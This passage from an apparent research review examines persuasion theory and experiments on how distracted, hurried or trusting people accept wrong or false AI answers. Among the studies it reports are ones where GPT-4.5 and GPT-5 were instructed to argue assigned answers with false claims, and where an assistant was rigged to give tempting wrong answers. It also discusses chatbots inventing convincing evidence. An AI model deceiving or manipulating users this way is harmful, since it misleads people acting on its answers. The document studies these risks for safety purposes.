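Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied motivation instead. They played 145 University of Missouri students recorded arguments for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. Half the students had read that the requirement might start the following year, early enough that it could affect them. The rest had read that it might start in 10 years. The researchers attributed the arguments either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton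 professor or to a class at a local high school.

The strong version used statistics and other evidence, such as a claim that the exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who took such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long, so students could not use length as a cue.

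The table shows each group's average attitude as a standardised score, where higher numbers mean more support for the exam. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, from the school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
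| Weak, from the school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, the strong arguments had an average advantage of about 1.1 points over the weak ones, and the source made a difference of about 0.1. When it was 10 years away, the advantage of strong arguments fell to about 0.3, while the advantage of the expert source rose to about 0.7. Both shifts were statistically significant.

The evidence that low motivation helps a weak argument is less clear. Weak arguments from the commission did better when the exam was distant (0.25) than when it was near (−0.38), but weak arguments from the school class did not. This suggests that inattention helped a weak argument only when it came with a favourable cue, such as an expert source. Each group had only about 18 students, and the difference for the commission's weak arguments was not statistically significant on its own. Still, the weak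 message from an expert source is the experiment's closest match to a poorly supported chatbot answer in an authoritative tone.

Petty and Cacioppo tested the effect of message length in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read a proposal for the same kind of exam, again due either the next year or in 10 years. It contained three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. When the exam was 10 years away, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, and their quality made little difference. When it was a year away, adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive, but adding weak ones made it less so. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, attribute such results to people assuming that a longer message is a stronger one. Chatbots can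 exploit this assumption because they can produce nine arguments almost as easily as three.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is a similar theory. In this model, people can process a message systematically, by examining its content, or heuristically, by applying a simple rule such as "experts are usually right", and they can do both at once. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), people with a personal stake in an issue were persuaded more by six arguments than by fewer, whether or not they liked the speaker. People without a stake were influenced by the speaker's likability but not by the number of arguments. The model's sufficiency principle, which Chaiken and colleagues set out later, holds that people think until they are as confident as they feel they need to be. A fluent answer could therefore make a tired user confident too soon, so that they stop thinking. A warning could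 keep them thinking, either by lowering that confidence or by convincing them that the decision requires more of it.

### People must also take the message in

The classic experiments were designed so that people would receive the whole message. Petty and colleagues played it through headphones to students in separate cubicles. Students who heard eight strong arguments later recalled about four on average, and those who heard eight weak ones recalled about three. Recall did not depend on whether the exam might affect them. Someone skimming a message on a phone in bed could miss far more of it.

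McGuire's account, which dates from the late 1960s, makes this part of the theory. He divided persuasion into reception, which means paying attention to a message and understanding it, and yielding, which means accepting it. The chance that a message persuades someone is then:

chance of persuasion = chance of reception × chance of yielding after reception

Some characteristics make people more likely to take in an argument but less likely to accept it. An intelligent person, for example, may be more likely to follow a complicated argument but also more likely to notice its flaws. Distraction may do the reverse, making people less likely to take in an argument but more likely to accept what they do take in.

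The following numbers are illustrative. They assume that distraction raises the chance of yielding from 0.30 to 0.45, because people think of fewer objections.

| Reader and message | Chance of reception | Chance of yielding | Chance of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reader | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Distracted reader, long message | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Distracted reader, short message | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

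Distraction makes the long message less persuasive and the short one more persuasive, although the distracted reader is equally willing to yield to both. With these numbers, a distracted reader is easier to persuade than an undistracted one only if their chance of reception is above 0.6. At 0.6, multiplying by their 0.45 chance of yielding gives 0.27, the same chance of persuasion as for the undistracted reader.

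The example assumes weak arguments. If the arguments are strong, the 1976 experiment suggests that distraction also reduces yielding, because people have fewer favourable thoughts. Both numbers then fall, and the message becomes less persuasive whatever its length. Together, the two theories give a fairly clear prediction for strong arguments, but the prediction for weak ones depends on how much of the message people take in.

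A warning is also a message that people have to notice and accept. A distracted user may be less likely to notice it but more likely to accept it if they do. The net effect of distraction could differ between the warning and the AI's answer, particularly if the answer fills the screen and the warning is one grey line at the bottom.

Petty and colleagues found evidence against one simple version of McGuire's idea. Among students who heard the same version of the message, those who remembered more arguments did not agree with it more (the correlations were 0.05 for strong arguments and −0.09 for weak ones). They concluded that what people think of an argument matters more than whether they memorise it. But all of these students had listened to the message, so the result is weak evidence about people who stop after one paragraph. Those readers might also be persuaded by just a cue and a conclusion,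 such as the length of an answer and the words "safe to take".

### Criticisms of the model

One criticism of the ELM is that it defines strong arguments by their effects. Before their experiments, Petty and colleagues showed a range of arguments to other people. They classed an argument as strong if it produced mainly favourable thoughts and as weak if it produced mainly counterarguments. *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's "Strong" and "Weak" Arguments* (2002) discusses an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe that if attentive people failed to prefer the strong arguments, researchers could blame their choice of arguments rather than the model.

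This is a good objection to using the ELM as a theory of what makes an argument convincing, but a weaker objection to the model's prediction about distraction. The preliminary test measures how people respond when they think about the arguments, not how they will respond when distracted. An experiment could still find that distraction leaves the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments unchanged, which would count against the model.

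The definition also leaves unclear what attentive people respond to. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that earlier ELM studies had confused an argument's valence, which is how desirable the claimed consequence is, with its strength, which is how well the argument shows that the consequence is likely. "This supplement will cure your insomnia" has high valence even if no evidence supports it. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied the two separately and found that arguments with higher valence made a text more persuasive. A person can therefore think at length about a message and still be swayed by how attractive its promise is.

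A more serious problem for AI safety is that a "strong" argument in these experiments need not be true. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that researchers may have to fabricate information to create one. A convincing clinical trial invented by a chatbot is a strong argument in this sense, so under the ELM it should persuade attentive readers more than distracted ones. Careful thought protects people only if they know enough to spot the invention or if they check it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even people who engaged with the conversation were poor at recognising inaccurate claims. The prediction that tired people are easier to mislead therefore applies best to false claims with visibly poor support.

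Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenge the idea of two routes. In their "unimodel", arguments and cues are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. An expert's support is a reason to believe a claim, just as a statistic is. They argue that cues seemed to work differently from arguments in the classic experiments because the information about the source was usually short and simple, while the arguments were long and difficult. People who were not trying hard would use whichever evidence was easier to process.

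Defenders of the ELM can reply that it already allows the same information to act as an argument for one person and a cue for another, and that trusting a source differs from examining its claims, even if both involve reasoning. If the unimodel is right, a tired person can use good evidence as long as it is short and easy to understand, so a plain warning next to a false claim might work where a long explanation would not. This is also compatible with the ELM, which counts how easy a message is to understand as part of a person's ability to process it.

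The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) combined the results of earlier studies and found that when an issue affected people's own outcomes, as the exam did, those with more at stake were more persuaded by strong arguments. They were also less persuaded by weak arguments, but this effect was somewhat inconsistent. The effect for weak arguments matters more here because it is the evidence that motivated people resist a poor case better than unmotivated people do.

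One possible explanation is that a personal stake does not always make people think without bias. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, calls the results of studies of personal stake "somewhat unstable". It proposes that a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking only when people have few existing ideas about the topic, and reports two experiments that give this some support.

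*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes an attempt to find the effect of length in another setting. The researchers gave students three or nine arguments and made some of them feel more involved by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. Neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant overall effect on any measure. The arguments were of only moderate quality, which could explain why adding more did not sway involved students, but it does not explain why nine arguments persuaded uninvolved students no more than three did.

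The communication researcher James Stiff used a meta-analysis to criticise the ELM on different grounds. His paper *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* favours a theory based on Daniel Kahneman's work on attention, in which mental capacity is limited but can expand to meet demand. On this view, people who become more involved may pay more attention to both the arguments and the source, rather than switching from one to the other. Petty, Cacioppo and two colleagues published a reply in 1987. The 1986 version of the ELM does allow for both kinds of influence at once, since it claims only that cues become *relatively* less important as people examine the arguments more. That makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute, because many mixtures of the two would fit it.

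### A test with AI conversations

Most of this evidence comes from students and fixed messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used a language model to test whether more elaboration leads to more persuasion. In May 2024, they ran two preregistered survey experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in one of four ways:

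- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's characteristics and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change their minds.

The researchers expected the persuasive effect to grow in that order, partly because they thought conversation would lead people to engage more with the arguments. But the generic message worked about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation. Compared with control groups, the AI typically moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest method and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points between methods, so the researchers probably didn't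 miss a large advantage for the conversations.

Argyle and colleagues suggest that the established theories may need to be revised or replaced, but they warn against reading too much into the results. The experiments count against the simple idea that a short conversation persuades people more by making them think more. But the ELM predicts that extra thought makes a message more persuasive only if the thoughts are mainly favourable. These participants were hearing arguments against their own views, so a conversation might have led some to agree more and others to think of more counterarguments, with little change in the average.

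It is also unclear how much the conversations increased elaboration. A participant can type a reply without weighing the argument, and someone who reads a single message can think about it carefully. All the participants were paid, and the researchers had chosen the survey company partly because its respondents tend to be attentive, so those who got the single message may already have been thinking about it as much as they were going to. In the motivational interview, the AI supplied no new arguments, so that method differed from the others in more than the amount of thought it invited.

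The researchers deliberately kept the main arguments similar across the methods, which made the comparison fairer. But this meant they could not run the standard ELM test, which compares responses to strong and weak arguments. They also measured the effects in the same survey as the conversations, so they did not test whether the conversations produced more durable attitudes.

Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and longer conversations and found larger effects, but they did not isolate elaboration either. In a more direct test of the ELM, an AI would make strong arguments to some people and weak ones to others, and the researchers would distract half of each group. If the theory is right, distraction should make the strong arguments less persuasive and, provided people still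 take in enough of the message, the weak ones more persuasive.

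## How much effort people put into judging AI answers

The elaboration likelihood model predicts what happens when people give a message little thought (the peripheral route), but not how often AI users do so. In *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model*, Hou (2025) classed 90.5 percent of 11,942 online comments about AI-generated rumours as signs of the peripheral route, but this is weak evidence about chatbots. The comments came from Chinese video, social media and news sites in July 2024, and responded to fabricated stories such as the collapse of an ancient cliffside monastery. Hou did not study anyone using a chatbot or measure whether the commenters believed the rumours.

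The coding also treats emotion as a lack of thought. Three quarters of the "peripheral" comments mainly expressed a feeling, and many demanded punishment for whoever had spread the rumour. People who demand punishment have presumably concluded that the story is false, and some may have examined it closely first. Hou also counted "Waiting for the official announcement" as peripheral, although waiting is a sensible response to a suspicious video. The 90.5 percent figure describes how people write comments and is weak evidence of how they think.

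### What people check

Many users say they check AI answers at least some of the time. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0 percent of participants said they always verified factual content, and 51.6 percent said the same of numbers. Respondents to the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking only to a moderate degree. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise, and only 38.9 percent said a high-stakes subject prompted them to check.

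Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, and logged how often the students hovered over or clicked on the references. Both rates were below 25 percent for every chatbot. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22 percent and a click rate of about 12 percent. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

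A study of twelve students cannot show how often the public checks AI answers, and questions such as why leaves change colour give people little reason to check. On the other hand, the researchers had asked these students to judge accuracy, which ordinary users are not asked to do. The low click rates do not necessarily contradict the surveys. Looking for more information online was among the most common ways of checking in *When Should I Trust This?*, and a log of clicks on a chatbot's references would not record it. Survey respondents may also overstate how careful they are.

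In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to compare its answer with other sources. Those who knew more about chatbots did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Counting checks is therefore an incomplete measure of how well people judge an answer. A more direct method is to give people wrong answers and see how many they accept.

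### Shaw and Nave's experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly controlled when an AI assistant was right. They used seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

In the first of three preregistered studies, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants with access to the assistant opened it for just over half of the puzzles.

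People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct, a rise of 25 percentage points, and 31.5 percent right when it was wrong, a fall of 14 points (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include puzzles for which participants never opened the assistant. If the assistant made a difference only when participants opened it, it raised their accuracy by roughly 46 points when it was correct and lowered it by roughly 27 points when it was wrong.

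Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. That figure is too high as a measure of the AI's influence, because many of them would have chosen the tempting answer without help. The 14-point fall is a better measure because it is relative to people who had no assistant. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, even though about half its answers were wrong.

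In the second study, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. In both studies, everyone had the assistant for all but one puzzle, which served as a baseline. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

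| Study and condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second study, unlimited time | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second study, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third study, no money or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third study, money and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

For the second study, the last two columns cover only people who opened the assistant at least twice.

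Time pressure made people less accurate with or without the AI, but it did not clearly make them defer to it more. Hurried people opened the assistant slightly less often (49.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.9) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 percent, compared with 74.6). In a combined analysis of all three studies, time pressure lowered the share of people given a wrong answer who rejected it and solved the puzzle correctly by about 12 points, to 6.2 percent. But the share who rejected the wrong answer and then made a mistake of their own rose by about 8 points, so most of the change was in how well people reasoned after resisting the AI.

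Money and feedback had a larger effect. Together they raised how often people rejected the assistant's wrong answers from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, and made people more likely to follow its correct ones. Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender can be reduced but not eliminated.

Money and feedback also made people much better at the baseline puzzle, which they did without AI. With a wrong AI answer available, the motivated group did about 19 points worse than on the baseline puzzle, and the other group about 12 points worse. This suggests that motivation improved people's reasoning without reducing the harm from bad advice. The baselines are rough, however, because each person did only one puzzle without the assistant.

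People's responses to wrong answers also varied with personality and ability. The combined analysis covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, including a small online repeat of the first study. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, an increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition roughly halved the odds of accepting its answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. The same increase in trust in AI more than quadrupled those odds. In the first study, people with a high need for cognition also consulted the assistant less often, so they may have avoided some errors by not asking.

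### Whether adopting an answer is persuasion

Someone who types in an AI's answer to a puzzle may not believe it. Most participants had little to gain from being right, and copying was easier than working the answer out. The rise in confidence suggests that many did believe the answers, but the studies did not test whether those beliefs lasted. The puzzles also involved no political loyalties or long-held opinions, so changing someone's vote is presumably harder than getting them to accept an answer to a puzzle.

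Following the assistant could also be reasonable. Participants did not know the researchers had rigged it, and an ordinary chatbot might have solved most of these puzzles correctly. Shaw and Nave accept that it can be sensible to rely on a system that usually does better than people do on their own. They also inferred a lack of scrutiny from participants' answers. Some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Advice to think harder would help people who had not examined the explanation, but might do little for those who had and still missed the flaw.

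Even so, the puzzles resemble the supplement case more than most political experiments do. The sleepless user asks a factual question, probably has no firm view and wants an answer to act on. If the answer is wrong and the user orders the supplement, the possible harm is the same whether or not a psychologist would call this persuasion. The distinction matters more for predicting what would protect the user, because someone looking for an answer may have no reason to resist the AI's claims, unlike someone defending an existing belief.

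### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false claims.

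In the first four conversations, the AI advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often the AI changed people's minds in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
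|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people to give up a correct answer 48 percent of the time. Their average confidence in those answers had been 95 percent, and Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3 percent would have switched by chance. The result suggests that people without feedback hardly took the assistant's record into account. It does not show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive, because the gap between 48 and 38 percent is not statistically significant.

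The instructions also warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Since everyone in these conversations got the same instructions, the experiments cannot show whether the warning helped, but many people were still open to persuasion despite it.

The experiments may have made it harder to resist persuasion than it would be in ordinary life. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult other sources, which is the most useful thing a doubtful user could do, and excluded those who admitted doing so. They also did not pay for accuracy, so participants may not have been very motivated. But they excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, so the sample was probably more attentive than typical late-night chatbot users.

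People sometimes followed an advisor even after recognising that it was unreliable. In the first experiment, people whose advisor had repeatedly been wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they adopted its answer in 61 percent of the final conversations. A safeguard that relies on users can therefore fail when they notice the problem but don't act on it.

Prior knowledge gave some protection. Across the four experiments, people who were 50 percent confident in their answer were almost as easy to persuade of something false as of something true. Among those who were 90 percent confident, the AI was about 17 points more successful when it argued for the truth. But people usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, where truth had the smallest advantage. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion on it.

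Need for cognition was the trait most clearly linked to resistance. In the first three experiments, the AI was 3.9 percentage points less likely to persuade people for each standard deviation increase in the trait. This link narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of traits tested, but a similar link with changes in confidence remained significant.

These are correlations. Jones and colleagues measured how much people enjoy thinking but did not change it, so the cause could be something that tends to go with the trait, such as reasoning ability or lower trust in AI. The difference is also modest. A person one standard deviation above average would be about 8 points less likely to give in than someone one standard deviation below, whereas feedback reduced the unreliable assistant's success by 27 points in the conversations about confidently correct answers.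 The trait may also give little protection against a falsehood backed by arguments that seem strong, since careful thinkers respond more to strong arguments.

### Why people argue back less with AI

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 65 percent for human advisors. The AI was already ahead in the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a track record. But the two wrote very different messages, so the comparison does not show whether people also treat an AI differently because they know it is an AI.

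In *From People to Prompts*, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino (2026) had participants discuss matters of opinion with a partner, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

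Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed by its programming. Arguing with AI would then seem to have little point.

Arguing also affects the person who does it. Suppose an AI recommends evening exercise to someone who prefers mornings. If they reply that they are always too tired by evening and end up skipping it, they have reminded themselves of a good reason to prefer mornings. If they just type "OK", the AI's reasons may be the only ones they consider. The students in the 1976 distraction experiment were too busy to object to weak arguments, while Tomaino's participants apparently saw no reason to object.

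Cause and effect could be partly reversed, since people already coming round to the AI's view have less to argue about. Some may also think of objections without typing them. If Tomaino's explanation is right, telling people they are talking to an AI could make them less resistant, the opposite of what disclosure rules intend. Even rested users might be affected, because this low effort comes from a belief about AI rather than from fatigue.

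That belief is sometimes accurate. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's answers to a business case, and the model defended its original position more strongly the harder they pushed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 gave up its assigned position in about 5 percent of conversations across the first three experiments, and GPT-5 never did in its 702 conversations. However, the researchers had instructed both models to persuade. Even if a chatbot never gives way, arguing with it may help users, because arguing can remind them of what they already know.

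### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

If people accept wrong answers because they do not care enough to check, giving them more reason to care should help. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with 52 people who diagnosed an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures. They examined 40 X-ray images alone and then again with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. One group was told the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other was told it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but had to be more accurate to keep it.

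With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. When participants had diagnosed an image correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, the typical person in the low-stakes group kept the correct diagnosis 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the high-stakes group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so the study suggests, but does not firmly establish, that the high-stakes group deferred more to the AI.

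In Johnson's study, some participants received wrong advice after making a correct diagnosis. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra deliberation time multiplied the odds of keeping that diagnosis by about 3.1. In the high-stakes group, the figure was about 1.0 (3.09 × 0.32), so extra time made no difference. Johnson reports that participants with more at stake deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the statistical model doesn't support that stronger claim. Extra time may not have helped them because the task left people unsure of their own judgement, and anxious participants preferred to share responsibility with the AI. A worried person reading about a drug interaction might respond the same way.

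A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of effort. Its 2,784 participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly from an AI. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the others also had to enter the correct value.

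People who had to enter a value made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other factors. The extra work seems to have discouraged careless objections as well as justified ones.

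Chatbot users are usually in a similar position to the people who had to enter a value, because accepting an answer takes no effort but rejecting one means finding a better answer elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Beck and colleagues' main test, four of the seven AI figures were wrong, so reluctance to object left many errors uncorrected. With a chatbot that is nearly always right, the same reluctance would cause fewer mistakes and might prevent some, although a rare error could still be serious.

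Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10 percent, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, and some people may already have been trying as hard as they could. Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped figures, but only 31 percent of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. More effort may therefore not help people who lack the knowledge to spot a mistake.

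The money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study helped people reject wrong answers, and feedback may have mattered more. Jones and colleagues found large benefits from feedback without paying for accuracy, whereas Beck and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus alone. Shaw and Nave always combined money with feedback, so the two effects can't be separated in their study. Outside a laboratory, people often don't get quick feedback. For example, someone who takes a useless supplement may never find out that the advice was wrong.

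### Persuasion people choose and influence they do not

Experiments on AI persuasion usually begin with people who have agreed to talk to the AI. Uninterested people might never start such a conversation, or might leave before the AI makes its case. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

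Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with AI were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages. But a voter can see a single message while scrolling, whereas a conversation requires them to take part, so unmotivated people can easily avoid the more persuasive format. This is a strong objection to the idea that chatbots will win elections by persuading uninterested voters.

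Estimates of campaign costs are consistent with this. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would make AI persuasion 25 to 52 percent cheaper, which could matter in a close election. The dollar figures include the cost of reaching people. An AI conversation costs very little to run, so much of the expense is presumably getting voters to take part.

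The objection is much weaker when people open a chatbot for some other reason. Jones and colleagues cite research showing that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. In these conversations, a false claim or slanted recommendation can influence people who never chose to hear a case for it. Someone who asks which supplement to buy, for example, may not be motivated enough to assess the evidence behind the answer.

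This kind of influence has limits. A political group can put its message into someone's everyday conversations only if it can affect what the chatbot says, although a developer could do so directly and ordinary errors happen without planning. The user may also read only a sentence or two. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a bare statement of the wrong answer changed people's minds 17 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a conversation. However, those people had been confident and correct, while someone asking a real question may have no answer to defend.

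An AI also doesn't always need a long conversation to influence people. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and Shaw and Nave's assistant lowered people's accuracy with only an answer and a short explanation. Chen and colleagues' estimates apply to campaigns that must first find voters and hold their attention. Nobody has to pay for the attention of someone who has already opened a chatbot to ask about a supplement.

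## Distraction and time pressure

Distracted people may differ from attentive ones in other ways, so researchers usually have to cause distraction themselves to isolate its effect. They impose cognitive load, a demand on attention or working memory, on randomly chosen participants and compare them with the rest. The method matters because a person can fail to resist a false claim at several points. Someone reading a chatbot's answer might overlook or misread the warning below it, fail to think of an objection, or understand that the claim is doubtful and act on it anyway.

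| Method | What participants do | What it mainly takes from them |
|---|---|---|
| Memory load | Hold digits or a pattern in mind while reading | Room to recall an objection and compare it with the claim |
| Second task | Watch for a number or count words while reading | Attention to the text, so that they miss or misunderstand parts of it |
| Interruption | Respond to a signal just after reading | The chance to reject a claim they have already understood |
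| Deadline | Answer within a few seconds | Time to recall objections, and sometimes time to finish reading |

These methods overlap. For example, a deadline can make people skip the end of a text, and a hard second task also uses up working memory. All of them differ from reading on a phone at home in the evening, because participants have to keep reading, while a distracted user can stop.

### Whether people believe what they read by default

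The best-known experiments on distraction and false claims tested a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, reasoned that if Spinoza was right, interrupted people should mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

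The researchers told 35 students at the University of Texas that they would be learning words from Hopi, a Native American language. A screen showed statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", usually followed by the word "true" or "false". The Hopi nouns were made up. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the label appeared, and the students had to press a button as quickly as possible. By then they had read the statement and probably the label, so the tone mainly interfered with what they did after reading.

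In a later test, the students correctly identified 55 percent of both the true and the false statements that no tone had interrupted. Of the interrupted statements, they correctly identified 58 percent of the true ones but only 35 percent of the false ones. Forgetting does not easily explain the difference. The students were no more likely to mistake interrupted statements for ones they had never seen, and when they misjudged a new statement, they called it false more often than true. But each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the 35 percent comes from about 70 answers.

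Another of their experiments, with 18 students in the analysis, tested something closer to a warning. The students watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was real or fake, either just before or just after seeing his face. Interruption lowered correct answers about the fake smiles from 65 to 35 percent but did not lower them for the real ones. Learning that a smile was fake before seeing it protected students from this effect no better than learning it afterward.

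In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether people would also act on false information. Participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports as the text moved across a screen. They knew that black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while they read the false statements. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years. The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, on the site Read the Sequences, discusses these experiments and gives the average recommended prison sentences.

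| Effect of the false statements | Full attention | Watching for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Made the crime sound worse | 7.03 years | 11.15 years |
| Made the crime sound less serious | 6.03 years | 5.83 years |

Distraction widened the gap between the two kinds of report from one year to more than five. Nearly all of the increase came from the incriminating falsehoods, which suggests that distracted readers absorb some false statements more than others. In a further experiment, where participants judged how much they liked a college student, time pressure had a similar effect to distraction.

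### What later experiments found

Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the crime-report experiment in French and got a different result. In their first experiment, 74 students heard one speaker read the true statements in the reports and another read the false ones. Half of the students also had to count forms of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). In the second, 43 other students read the reports on a screen, with true statements in green and false ones in red, and about half of them also searched for digits. The false statements influenced students' judgements of the criminals in both experiments, but distraction did not significantly increase that influence.

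A modest effect of distraction is still possible. Pantazi and colleagues based the sample size for their judgement test on the very large effect in the 1993 study, and a test with 43 people could easily miss a smaller one. The false statements did have a somewhat larger effect on the distracted readers (1.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.00), although this difference could be due to chance. The distracted readers also gave the right response on only 18 percent of the digit trials, while guessing between the two buttons would have given about 50 percent, so many of them were probably not responding at all. However, they remembered fewer statements correctly, so the task did take up some of their attention.

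The results for undistracted students matter more for AI safeguards. These students knew which statements were false, but they still judged a criminal more harshly after hearing or reading incriminating falsehoods. They also misremembered false statements as true more often than true statements as false. Pantazi and colleagues found the same bias when the reports contained equal numbers of true and false statements. The memory bias largely disappeared when the statements came in a list instead of a story, perhaps because people could store each one with its label. *Processing of veracity cues* reports a similar bias, which changed little when the labels were harder to tell apart.

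Pantazi and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because people remember a statement but forget the label that came with it. If so, removing distractions would not be enough, since someone could read a chatbot's warning, take it seriously and still remember only the claim a week later.

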